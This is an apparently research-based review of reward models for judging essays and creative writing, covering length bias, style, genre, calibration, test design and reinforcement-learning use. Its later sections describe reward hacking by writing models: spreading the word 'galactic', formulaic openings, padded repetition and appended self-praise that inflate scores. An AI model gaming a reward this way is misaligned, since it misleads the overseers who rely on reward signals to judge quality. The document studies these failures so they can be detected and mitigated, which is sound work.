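An adjustment that works across a whole dataset may fail among responses to the same prompt. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) retested the method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* on five reward models. Across all responses, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four newer models favoured shorter ones after the adjustment, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. The slope for essays A and B should therefore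 come from comparisons within prompts.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues corrected length bias inside the reward model. They compared its internal representations of wordy and concise versions of the same correct answers, then removed the average difference from the representation used for scoring. In best-of-64 selection tests, the average strength of the correlation between length and score within prompts fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 also fell, from 70.1% to 69.3%. A team could try this with plain and padded versions of the same essays, but the published tests used chatbot responses and mathematics answers.

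Reducing length bias can encourage other faults. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised long responses while training a small Llama model, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Expressing doubt takes extra words, so a length penalty on essays could remove useful qualifications.

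### How much of the length effect is real?

The main objection to these remedies is that a developed argument takes space. Essay B may be longer because it answers counterarguments that A leaves out, and an adjustment that removes the whole effect of length also removes the credit for those answers. The method in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* assumes that, on average, texts of every length are equally good. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) questions whether human preferences are independent of length, since people often favour detailed responses and sometimes ask for them.

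The winner in the worked example depends on how much of the 0.5 points per doubling is bias.

| Points per doubling that are bias | B's adjusted score | Winner (A scores 6.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | B |
| 0.2 | 7.0 | B |
| 0.3 | 6.9 | tie |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | A |

Human scores for a sample of the essays can help estimate this. If readers' scores rise by 0.3 points per doubling of length and the model's rise by 0.5 on the same scale, the team should subtract only the extra 0.2 per doubling, and B still scores higher. This treats the readers' preference for length as justified, but people can also mistake length for quality.

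Controlled changes to a text can separate the effect of adding content from the effect of adding words. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare different versions of its own answers. It preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones, and ordinary answers to concise ones. But an answer pasted three times won less than half of its comparisons with a single copy, and long answers full of irrelevant detail also did badly. Length alone therefore doesn't explain GPT-4's preferences, though the experiment doesn't show how much detail human readers want.

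Comparing texts of the same length avoids having to decide how much credit length deserves. Hu and colleagues built a version of AlpacaEval that compares each response with a reference response of similar length. Training a chatbot on preference pairs improved its win rate less on this version than on the original, which suggests that length had exaggerated the gain. In *ODIN*'s human study, eight students compared responses from models whose responses had similar average lengths. They preferred the models trained with *ODIN*'s reward to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

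A team could do the same with essays A and B by having an editor cut B to 1,200 words. Suppose 60% of readers prefer the full B to A, but only 45% prefer the shortened B. B's advantage then depends on its extra 1,200 words. To test whether readers value the content of those words or just the added length, the team can show other readers A beside a padded 2,400-word version that adds nothing new. If these readers prefer the original A, they aren't rewarding length alone, so B's extra content probably explains its advantage. If the reward model scores the padded A higher than the original, it has a length bias that these readers don't share.

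The assignment determines which comparison matters. If it sets a limit of 1,200 words, B exceeds it, and the shortened version is the fair one to judge. If it sets no limit, readers should compare the full essays and decide whether B uses its extra space well. People labeling the training pairs need the same instructions about length, or the reward model may learn to give credit for development that the word limit doesn't allow.

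## Judging more complex and more skilled writing

A text can be the same length as a reward model's training texts and still be harder to judge. A model that has learnt to spot errors may have to judge style and argument instead. It may also have to judge an unfamiliar genre, or choose between two excellent texts after training on middling ones. For example, a model trained on students' letters about library opening hours might have to pick the more persuasive of two error-free letters, judge a short story set in the library, or rank the finalists in a letter-writing competition.

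### From spotting errors to judging style

WritingPreferenceBench, the test set in *Beyond Correctness*, removes the easiest clues to quality. Ying and colleagues had 20 language models write five responses each to requests in 51 categories, including poems, scripts, product reviews and argumentative essays. An automatic filter discarded the roughly 15% of responses that had serious grammatical mistakes or factual inconsistencies, or that ignored the request. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, and the researchers converted the scores into 1,800 preference pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. They kept a pair only if the scores were at least 1 point apart and at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better.

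In English, the preferred texts averaged 2.9 and the rejected ones 1.6. A typical pair therefore consists of a publishable text and a competent or formulaic one, so the test shifts both from errors to style and towards excellent writing. The table shows how often each reward model chose the preferred text in the version revised in January 2026.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
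| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Sequence classifier | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Sequence classifier | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Sequence classifier | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| AceMath-7B | Sequence classifier | 46.8% | 53.5% |

The sequence classifiers average 52.7% accuracy, barely better than guessing, although the two Skywork models are right on more than 90% of RewardBench pairs. Classifiers that stay accurate when the length of their training texts changes can still fail when texts are judged on a different basis.

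Length is unlikely to be the main cause. Chen and colleagues sorted a sample of the same benchmark into four groups by length and tested four general language models on each group. Accuracy didn't fall as the texts got longer, and some models did better on the longer ones.

The classifiers' average has two weaknesses, though. Nvidia built AceMath-7B to judge solutions to mathematics problems, so its failure on poems and stories isn't surprising. Its English results also match Skywork-Gemma's in seven of the eight genres and in the average, so one row was almost certainly copied, for the most part, from the other by mistake. Without both models' English results, the classifiers' average rises to 54.7%. RM-Mistral's 62.6% in English is far above what guessing could produce on 1,200 pairs, so the classifier design doesn't rule out some ability to judge style.

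### Does reasoning in words help?

Ying and colleagues conclude that judging style may require a model to reason in words before it chooses, as the three generative models do. They support this by comparing one generative model's 81.8% in English with the 52.7% average of four other models across two languages. But across both languages, the three generative models average 64.6%, and the two weaker ones average 58.1%, so one model accounts for more than half of the generative models' lead.

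A later test did not reproduce that model's result. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 59.8% for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B on the same benchmark. The paper's own system, Rubric-ARM, uses one model to write criteria for the request and another to compare the texts against them. Training alternates between the two models and rewards each when the final choice matches people's preference. Rubric-ARM scored 63.2%, the highest in the paper's comparison, but RM-Mistral scored almost the same in English without writing any reasoning.

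The order of the texts might explain some of the 22-point difference. Ying and colleagues don't report showing each pair in both orders. If the preferred text appeared more often in one position, a model with position bias could score far too high or too low. The bias can be large on these texts. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order, GPT-4o mini contradicted its first choice in 78.7% of pairs and Kimi-K2.6 in 10.6%.

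Length may also have affected the results. The researchers removed pairs with large differences in length, but the preferred English texts still average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts cause much of this gap, since the medians are 962 and 792. A team using the benchmark should therefore also report the accuracy of a baseline that always picks the longer text.

Chen and colleagues tested reasoning more fairly by running the same model, Qwen3-32B, with and without it. The model chose the preferred text in 63.9% of 526 pairs with reasoning and 61.6% without, a difference small enough that it could be chance. Among the 14 general language models that Ying and colleagues tested, those built to reason did no better than the others. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English and 42.0% in Chinese, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason first, scored 68.7% and 62.5%. A score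 of 42% on 600 pairs is too far below 50% to be chance, so o3 either tended to choose the texts that the annotators liked less or was affected by something else, such as the order of the texts.

Reasoning may help more when a model has learnt how to reason about writing. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trained generative reward models for stories in two stages, first on examples and then with reinforcement learning. On pairs judged by experts, the largest reached 68.3% accuracy, compared with 54.1% for a Bradley–Terry model. Even the 7-billion-parameter version reached 64.5%. The two designs were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. On Reddit stories, however, Fein and colleagues found that training their generative model to reason lowered its accuracy. A team should therefore test reasoning on its own essays before adopting it.

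### From one genre to another

Ying and colleagues also report that the same model's accuracy varies widely between genres. On Chinese poetry, Skywork-Gemma scored 81.8% and AceMath scored 18.2%. The genre seems to have only 11 pairs, because these scores equal 9/11 and 2/11, and almost every other score for Chinese poetry is also a whole number of elevenths. Random guessing on 11 pairs would score between 18% and 82% about 99% of the time.

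The results for English scripts are harder to dismiss, even though they appear to come from only 23 pairs. Thirteen of the 14 general language models scored below 50%, and three got only 4 pairs right. These models may share preferences about scripts that differ from the annotators', or the 23 pairs may be unusual.

The benchmark groups argumentative essays with CVs, meeting minutes and product manuals as "functional documents", with no separate result for essays. A school therefore can't use RM-Mistral's 65.2% on that group in English to predict how well the model would judge its essays.

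Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ESSAYBENCH*, studied genre more directly, using 728 prompts for Chinese essays. They divided the prompts into argumentative, narrative, descriptive and expository writing, and wrote separate criteria for each genre. For argumentative essays, the criteria cover the argument, evidence, methods of argument, logical development, expression and conclusion. A language model answers several questions about each criterion with scores from 1 to 10. In the total score, each level of criteria has three times the weight of the less advanced level below it.

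To check the scores, the researchers had seven language models write essays on 80 of the prompts. Fourteen annotators with training in Chinese linguistics compared every pair of essays on the same prompt, with three judgements per pair. All three judgements agreed on 58.1% of pairs. The table gives the rank correlation between the annotators' ranking and each judge's ranking, first with a general scoring guide and then with the criteria for the genre.

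| Judge and criteria | Argumentative | Narrative | Descriptive | Expository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general | .587 | .582 | .642 | .700 |
| GPT-4o, by genre | .754 | .773 | .700 | .707 |
| DeepSeek-R1, general | .745 | .764 | .709 | .778 |
| DeepSeek-R1, by genre | .795 | .838 | .839 | .791 |
| DeepSeek-V3, general | .744 | .635 | .656 | .656 |
| DeepSeek-V3, by genre | .670 | .648 | .796 | .554 |

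Genre criteria helped GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in every genre, but they made DeepSeek-V3 worse at judging argumentative and expository essays. Each genre has only 20 prompts, so the smaller differences are uncertain. DeepSeek-R1's overall correlation was .749 with the general guide, .803 with genre criteria, and .816 when the advanced criteria were also given extra weight, so most of the gain came from asking questions suited to the genre.

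These judges take their criteria from the instructions at the time of judging, so a team can change the genre by changing the instructions. A sequence classifier trained on scored paragraphs learns its criteria from its training texts, so a team that wants different criteria usually has to retrain it.

### Training one judge for several tasks

Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, trained SciRM, a generative model, to follow whatever criteria it receives. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. SciRM's input includes a text, a scoring guide and an example for each possible score. The model writes its reasoning and then a score, and training rewards it most when the score matches the correct one.

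A second training stage produces SciRM-Ref. The model receives its earlier reasoning without the score, rereads the criteria and scores the text again. It gains 1 point for correcting a wrong score and 0.5 for keeping a right one. It loses 0.5 for keeping a wrong score or replacing it with another wrong one, and 1 for abandoning a right one. This scheme trains the model to reconsider its judgement without changing it needlessly.

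The researchers trained both versions to judge the related-work sections of papers and how useful peer reviews are to authors. They then tested the models on two new tasks. One was to decide whether a revised paragraph followed an instruction and improved the text. The other was to decide whether two summaries reached the same verdict on a paper's novelty.

| Model | Related work (trained) | Peer reviews (trained) | Revisions (new) | Novelty (new) |
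|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 before this training | 76% | 49% | 73% | 71% |
| SciRM | 83% | 71% | 78% | 61% |
| SciRM-Ref | 83% | 69% | 78% | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B, without this training | 78% | 57% | 81% | 58% |
| o3-mini, without this training | 79% | 60% | 84% | 78% |

Training raised accuracy by about 20 points on peer reviews but by only 5 on revisions. Qwen3-8B, a newer model of similar size, did better on revisions without any of this training. Some skill carried over to the new task, but choosing a better starting model would have helped more.

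Şahinuç and colleagues present the novelty result as evidence that the second stage improves reasoning on new tasks. But the summaries agreed in 56 of the 76 pairs, so a model that always answered "same verdict" would also score 74%. When the researchers turned off SciRM-Ref's reasoning, its accuracy fell by 25 points on novelty and by only 1 to 5 on the other tasks. The 25-point drop comes from the smallest and least balanced test, and a model trained to reason may do badly without reasoning simply because the format is unfamiliar.

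They also trained a version without two of the criteria for peer reviews: whether a comment gives authors something to act on, and whether it refers to a specific part of the paper. On these criteria, this version did worse than the fully trained models but still beat most of the other models. This suggests that models handle a new criterion for a familiar kind of text more easily than a new task. A team moving from paragraphs to essays therefore has reason to include several kinds of writing and several criteria in its training data.

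### Removing requirements one at a time

Collecting expert judgements for every genre is expensive. Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, avoid most of this cost by creating responses whose ranking they can predict. They start with a writing request that has five requirements, such as a theme, a formal tone, a numbered list, a word limit and a particular closing sentence. DeepSeek-R1 answers the full request, then versions with one, two, three and four requirements removed. The responses should satisfy fewer of the original five requirements as more are removed from the request.

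This gives a test set, WEval, of 550 requests with five responses each. Ren and colleagues call it W²Bench in the published version, where it covers five task categories and seven types of requirement. The same method also produces training pairs, in which the response to the full request is preferred and a response to a reduced request is rejected. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learns from these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

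| Judge | Pairs in the expected order | All five in the expected order |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on such pairs | 97.3% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted as a judge | 96.8% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted as a judge | 92.9% | 60.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.7% | 32.9% |
| People | 97.9% | 79.4% |

(The paper defines the first measure as the share of responses in the right position. That can't be correct, because any wrong order misplaces at least two of the five, so a model with 78% perfect orders could not exceed 91%. The figures closely match the share of pairs in the right order.)

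The trained model did almost as well as people, and it still did well when GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the test responses. Ren and colleagues also used it as the reward model to train a small writing model, which raised the small model's score on a general writing benchmark from 57.0 to 64.4. Using a Skywork reward model instead raised the score only to 61.2.

But a missing requirement is closer to an error than to a difference in style. A judge can check whether an essay has a numbered list without deciding whether the essay is good. All five responses also come from the same writing model, so their prose may be equally skilled. The newer Skywork classifier scored 88.7% on these pairs, while an older one scored about 53% on WritingPreferenceBench, which suggests that noticing what a text lacks is much easier than judging its style. This way of making pairs suits assignments with many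 explicit requirements, but a reward model still needs expert judgements to learn what makes an argument persuasive.

### From middling to excellent prose

The *ESSAYBENCH* results suggest that judges tell weak essays from average ones more easily than they tell average ones from the best. Gao and colleagues took the top, middle and bottom essays from human rankings and checked how often a judge gave the better group higher scores. With the genre criteria, DeepSeek-R1 scored middle essays above bottom ones 97% of the time, but top essays above middle ones only 79% of the time. GPT-4o's figures were 93% and 66%.

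Uneven gaps in quality may also be part of the reason. Two of the seven writing models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-3.5, scored only 40.5 and 51.5 out of 100 on the full benchmark, while the other five scored between 72.7 and 75.4. The bottom essays probably came mostly from the two weak models, so the difference in quality was larger between bottom and middle than between middle and top. Best-of-N selection usually involves the harder comparison, between drafts of similar quality.

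Comparing human prose with a model's adds a further difficulty. In *StoryAlign* (2026), one method of judging stories was right on 94% of pairs written by language models but on only 54% of pairs with one human story and one model story. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that several general models did even worse on Synthetic Mirror, which pairs authors' paragraphs with AI imitations. GPT-4o chose the author's paragraph only 7.5% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 31.5%, although the later o3 reached 67.7%.

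One of their examples suggests why. A language model rated its own paragraph above one by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, partly because it judged her descriptions too literal. Plain description can be a weakness in a student's story, but Ernaux uses it deliberately. A judge that has learnt to reward imagery and emotional emphasis will mark down a writer who chooses to leave them out.

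### Adding literary prose with assigned scores

The best texts used to train Chakrabarty and colleagues' WQRM were edited AI drafts, so its training data had no excellent prose written by a person from the start. The researchers say the model therefore didn't fully learn to reward better human writing.

To fix this, the researchers added 180 paragraphs and retrained the model. Five award-winning authors wrote 100 of them, 20 each, and the researchers gave all of these a score of 10. The other 80 came from work that creative writing students published in literary magazines, and these got 7.5. Nobody scored the paragraphs individually. The researchers chose 7.5 because it is halfway between 5, which they treated as average, and 10.

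They then used the new model to score texts based on 50 passages by award-winning authors. The original passages had a median score of 8.9. Texts that language models wrote from a short description of each passage had medians between 4.8 and 6.6. With a detailed description, the newest models at the time, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 7.0, and students imitating the authors reached 8.6.

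These results show that adding a small number of paragraphs to the training data is enough for WQRM to score literary human prose well above AI prose. They are weaker evidence that it can recognise excellent writing, because the five authors in the added data also wrote some of the test passages, and the model may partly have learnt their styles. A fairer test would use only authors absent from the training data.

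The assigned scores also depend on who wrote a paragraph, so they don't show which of an author's paragraphs are better. A model can fit them by recognising features of published literary writing, without assessing how well a particular paragraph works. In the training data, students' scores were 2.5 points below those of award-winning authors, but the model gave students a median of 8.6, only 0.3 points below the award-winning authors. This may be because the model gives almost any literary human prose a high score, or because the students' imitations really were nearly as good as the originals.

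WQRM's score for a new text also depends partly on the researchers' choice of 10 and 7.5. If they had assigned 9 and 8, the order would have been the same but the model would have learnt different scores. A claim that authors beat AI by two or three points therefore depends on that choice.

A team that wants to judge excellent essays can borrow the idea but should get the scores from readers. It could mix published essays with student work, hide the writers' names, and have several people score them all on the same scale. If it has no time for that, using reputation to build preference pairs is safer than using it to assign scores, because the team then has to assume only that the published essay is better. The two essays in a pair should answer the same question, or the model may learn to prefer certain subjects. The published essays should also suit the assignment, since features that earn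 a 10 in literary fiction may be out of place in a history essay.

### What mathematics can and can't show

Researchers studying easy-to-hard generalisation test whether training on easy examples prepares a model for hard ones, and early results were encouraging. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Hase and colleagues found that language models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues trained reward models on easier mathematics problems and used them successfully to choose between solutions to harder ones.

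*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) later found clearer limits. It sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels, using a statistical method from educational testing. Models from several families did worse as the gap between training and test difficulty grew, whether the test questions were harder or easier. A small step up in difficulty may therefore be safe even when a large one isn't.

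Mathematics may be a poor guide to essays because a hard maths problem can have as definite an answer as an easy one. Researchers can check whether a reward model chose a correct solution even if few people could have found it. Essay labels, however, may become less reliable as the writing improves, because two excellent essays may differ by so little that random marking error often reverses their order.

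Chen and colleagues found that their judges were much more accurate when given a reference answer. Without one, the judges correctly decided whether a long piece of reasoning reached the right answer 54.9% of the time, slightly below their average of 57.7% on creative writing. With one, their accuracy rose to 81.7%. Creative writing has no equivalent reference, because one excellent story can't be used to check whether another is good.

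The standard can also change as writing improves. The rules for checking a proof stay the same as proofs get harder, but a rule that suits weak essays may penalise strong ones. Students often learn to state their main claim in the first paragraph, which helps a reader follow a simple argument. An experienced essayist may hold the claim back until the evidence has made it convincing, and a model trained on weaker essays could mistake this for a missing introduction.

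A team with graded essays can run its own easy-to-hard test by training one model on essays that scored between 3 and 6, and another on the same number of essays from the whole scale. Each model then picks the better essay in pairs where both scored 7 or more, and the team checks its choices against those of several experts who compared each pair directly. The paired essays should be similar in length and genre, so that they differ mainly in skill. If the two models do equally well and clearly beat guessing, the middling essays were enough for training. If the first model does worse, the team needs to add strong essays to its training data.

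## Checking the model on essays and using it as a reward

A team has to test its reward model on its own essays and with its own readers, because no published test covers that combination. One good test is enough if the reward model is only used to choose between finished drafts, but if it is used to train a writing model, it needs further checks throughout training because the texts it judges keep changing.

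### Building a test set

The test essays should match those the reward model will judge in use, in both length and type of writer. If it will choose between drafts by one writing model, pairing a student's essay with a machine's tests a different skill. The prompts should not appear in the reward model's training data. Both essays in a pair should answer the same prompt, and some pairs should have nearly equal lengths, so that a preference for longer texts can't raise the result on those pairs.

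Several people then read each pair, without knowing who wrote the essays or how the model scored them, and choose the better essay. Three readers per pair is a practical minimum, because three votes always produce a majority and show where people disagree. If a pair of 2,400-word essays takes 16 minutes to read, 200 pairs with three readers each take 160 hours of reading.

The readers' disagreements limit the accuracy any model can reach. Suppose each reader picks the better essay 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the others. Two readers will both be right 64% of the time and both be wrong 4% of the time, so they will agree on 68% of pairs. The majority of three readers will be right about 90% of the time, so even a perfect model would match the majority on only about 90% of pairs.

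| Each reader is right | Two readers agree | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58% | 78% | 84% |
| 80% | 68% | 90% | 94% |
| 90% | 82% | 97% | 99% |

A team can measure only the second column directly, but can use it to look up the others. A model with 75% accuracy is close to the limit if pairs of readers agree 58% of the time, and far below it if they agree 82%. These limits are approximate, because real readers often struggle with the same close pairs or share the same tastes. Having a fourth person judge every pair also helps. If the model matches the majority of the first three as often as the fourth person does, it is about as useful as one more reader.

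Overall accuracy can hide weaknesses, so the team should also report results by length, by genre and by how far apart the essays in each pair are in quality. Pairs on which all three readers agreed are usually easier than pairs that split them two to one. The team can run tests with shuffled or duplicated paragraphs at the same time, since these need no readers.

### How many pairs are enough?

Suppose the model picks the readers' choice in 150 of 200 pairs, an accuracy of 75%. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 3.1 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 6 points. The true accuracy is plausibly between 69% and 81%.

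| Independent pairs | Margin around 75% |
|---|---|
| 50 | 12 points |
| 100 | 8.5 points |
| 200 | 6 points |
| 400 | 4.2 points |
| 800 | 3 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many pairs. Breaking the results down widens the margin, because 200 pairs split evenly over four genres leave only 50 for each. A model that scores 70% on narratives and 80% on arguments in such a test may be equally good at both. The team should decide in advance which breakdown matters most and collect enough pairs for it.

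Comparing two reward models takes less data when both score the same pairs, because only the pairs where they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose model A gets 150 of the 200 pairs right and model B gets 160, and they disagree on 30 pairs, of which B is right on 20. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 10% of the time, so B's five-point lead is only weak evidence that it is better.

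The margins in the table are correct only if the pairs are independent, and pairs that share an essay are not. A team could save money by making the 200 pairs from 100 essays instead of 400, with five essays on each of 20 prompts and all ten possible pairs per prompt. Each essay would then appear in four pairs, so if the model badly overrates one weak essay, it can get up to four pairs wrong. With an average correlation of 0.1 between results on the same prompt, the 200 pairs carry as much information as 105 independent ones, and the margin grows from 6 points to about 8.

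Nobody knows that correlation beforehand, but the team can estimate the margin from its own results. It draws 20 prompts at random from its 20, allowing repeats, and recalculates the accuracy using all the pairs for each prompt drawn. After it repeats this a thousand times, the middle 95% of the accuracies gives a reasonable range.

### What a gap in scores means

Users of a reward model also need to know how much to trust its choice between two texts. If one essay scores 7.2 and another 6.9, readers may split almost evenly between them. Calibration links the size of the score gap to the share of readers who prefer the higher-scoring text.

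Chakrabarty and colleagues measured this for WQRM in a trial with nine professional writers. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 short drafts of fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. Versions of the same models, fine-tuned on professional edits, then produced 20 edits of each draft, and WQRM scored them. The writers ranked three texts from each set: the original draft, a randomly chosen edit and the highest-scoring edit. Three writers ranked each set, which gave 300 rankings.

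An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two texts 66% of the time overall. This fell to 55% when the scores were at most 0.5 points apart and rose to 80% when they were more than 3 points apart.

This makes it possible to turn a gap on WQRM's 1-to-10 scale into a rough probability that a writer prefers the higher-scoring text. Putting a one-point gap straight into the Bradley–Terry formula gives 73%. But if 80% of writers prefer the higher-scoring text when the gap is three points, the gap has to be multiplied by about 0.46 first, and one point then gives only 61%. The true figure may differ somewhat, because the 80% covers every gap above 3 points.

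The trial also tested best-of-20 selection. The edit that WQRM scored highest had an average rank of 1.58, where 1 is best. The random edit averaged 2.09 and the original draft 2.26. The top-scoring edit came first in all three genres and for both writing models, though its lead was clearer for fiction and for GPT-4o. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute these differences to WQRM's training data, which was mostly fiction and included nothing by Llama.

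WQRM also helped select the random edits, because the researchers had already discarded every edit that it scored below the original draft. An edit picked at random from all 20 might have ranked worse than 2.09.

A team can't apply these percentages to essays, because the texts were short and the three in each set were versions of one draft, so they mostly shared their content. Two essays by different writers also differ in argument and structure. Averaging the scores of six pieces also cancels some of the random error, so a one-point gap between two averages is stronger evidence than a one-point gap between two paragraphs.

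To re-measure calibration, the team can sort its 200 test pairs by the gap between the model's scores for the two essays, divide them into four groups of 50, and record how often readers preferred the higher-scoring essay in each group. If readers chose the higher-scoring essay only about half the time in the group with the smallest gaps, a person should decide those cases.

### Why test accuracy isn't enough for training

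The reward model has often overrated the draft it scores highest. Suppose the true quality of the drafts and the model's errors each have a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best-scoring of 20 drafts will score about 2.6 points above the typical draft but be only about 1.3 points better. Selection still helps, but a writing model trained on these scores also learns the features that misled the reward model.

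A feature that the reward model overrates can be too rare to affect a test. Suppose one draft in 1,000 ends with a paragraph that praises the essay, and the reward model adds a point for it. A test set of 400 essays probably contains no such paragraph. A training run of 200 steps with 512 drafts per step produces more than 100,000 drafts, so about 100 would contain it even if it never became more common. But those drafts tend to score higher than the others in their group, so training makes the paragraph more common until nearly every draft has it.

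Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, ran training of exactly this size on short stories. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with a Bradley–Terry reward model from *LitBench*, where the best models had picked the more upvoted story 78% of the time. The reward rose throughout training, but the stories' scores on a separate creative writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

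A second version of the training added penalties for such habits. Every five steps, a large language model read 32 recent drafts with their rewards, looked for patterns that the reward model seemed to encourage, and could add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model then checked every draft against the current list, and each fault it found lowered the draft's reward by half a point. Penalties that no longer applied to any draft were removed.

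| Measure | Reward model only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Best benchmark score during training | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Benchmark score at the end | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Average reward late in training | 12.19 | 10.93 |

The version with the lower reward scored higher on the story benchmark, so choosing by reward alone would have picked the wrong model. Baldo and colleagues also retrained a reward model on the faults they had found, but this did not prevent new hacking. The penalties slowed the decline in the benchmark score, but it still fell from 62.1 to 60.5.

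### What reward hacking looks like in prose

Some ways of gaming the reward model are easy to spot by reading a few dozen drafts side by side. While training *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu and colleagues noticed formulaic openings such as "Early morning...", which reliably scored well. The writing model also reached its target length by repeating passages with small changes, which avoided the penalties for repetition. It inserted sophisticated-sounding terms where they added nothing, because the reward model scored them slightly higher.

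Each of these would be harmless in a single essay. An essay can reasonably open with a scene set early in the morning, and experts use technical terms. A reader who sees one essay at a time, or a reward model that scores each draft separately, may therefore miss the problem.

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a cruder trick, in which the writing model appends a long explanation of how well its text meets the request. One of the paper's models later produced largely unreadable text, yet it got the highest score in the comparison, 8.87 out of 10, on WritingBench, a public benchmark judged by a small language model.

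Blocking one reward hack can lead to another. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a writing model trained against a small Qwen judge produced overlong replies, repeated earlier lines and put several alternative replies in brackets. The researchers added a reward based on length, and other hacks appeared. All these hacks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge not used in the training.

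A team should therefore check progress with a second judge that is not used in training, preferably one from another developer. It should also track average length, the most common opening words, and any unusual word that appears in a large share of drafts across many prompts. Human readers can compare early and late drafts for the same new prompts without knowing which is which. If they stop preferring the later drafts while the reward keeps rising, the team should return to an earlier version. In Baldo and colleagues' run without penalties, stopping at the peak would have avoided a drop of about four points.

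### Comparing each draft with a reference

A pairwise reward indicates which of two drafts is better, so training needs a way to turn comparisons into a reward for every draft in the group.

Jia and colleagues' method picks one of the group's 16 drafts at random as a reference. A generative reward model compares each of the other drafts with it. For each pair, the model writes out criteria and a critique, then scores both texts from 0 to 10. A draft that beats the reference gets a reward of 1, and any other draft gets −1. Because the reference comes from the current group, the standard rises as the writing model improves.

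A randomly chosen reference draft may be unusually good or bad. If it beats almost every other draft, nearly all of them get −1, which makes it hard to tell which are better. The method therefore skips any request where at least 13 of the 16 rewards are the same.

Jia and colleagues compared this generative model with an ordinary scalar reward model, which gives each text a single number. On a test of creative writing preferences, the scalar model was right on 64.7% of pairs and the generative one on 57.5%. On everyday writing such as text messages, the figures were 62.8% and 54.8%. The scalar model was trained on about 200,000 preference pairs, and the generative one mainly on about 10,000.

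They then trained writing models with each reward, starting once from a Qwen3 base model and once from a model they had already fine-tuned for writing. Training with the generative reward produced Writing-Zero from the base model and Writing-R1 from the fine-tuned one.

| Writing model | WritingBench | Researchers' own test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base model, scalar reward | 8.87 | 2.83 |
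| Writing-Zero | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned model, scalar reward | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Writing-R1 | 8.68 | 3.93 |

In the last column, the model trained with the less accurate reward model scored higher both times. But those scores come from an evaluation model that the researchers trained on human judgements of earlier responses to the same 211 requests. They report that it agrees closely with people. On the public benchmark, training with the scalar reward produced the higher score both times, and gibberish explains only the 8.87 score.

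The human evaluation covered only Writing-R1. Over 166 requests, evaluators preferred it to the fine-tuned model 47 times, preferred the fine-tuned model 13 times, and saw no difference in the rest. Against the version trained with the scalar reward, Writing-R1 won 28 times and lost 18, a lead that could easily be due to chance. These comparisons therefore show that training with the generative reward helped, but not that it helped more than training with the scalar reward.

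The evidence on reward hacking is stronger. Responses from the base model trained with the scalar reward were 45% longer than Writing-Zero's, and needless explanations took up about 22% of their length, compared with 4% for Writing-Zero. Comparing drafts may not be the reason, because the two reward models also differed in their training data, in whether they reasoned in words, and in the algorithm that used their judgements.

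### Separate rewards for quality, length and format

A single quality reward has to cover everything, including whether an essay is as long as requested. Wu and colleagues instead trained *LongWriter-Zero* with three rewards. The quality reward came from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on human preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

For the length reward, another language model predicted a suitable range for each request. If the request called for a 3,000-word essay, any draft of 2,700 to 3,300 words received the full reward of 1. A shorter draft received its length divided by 2,700, so 1,800 words earned 0.67. The reward also fell gradually above 3,300 words. The format reward checked that each response had one planning section followed by one answer, and it penalised repeated content.

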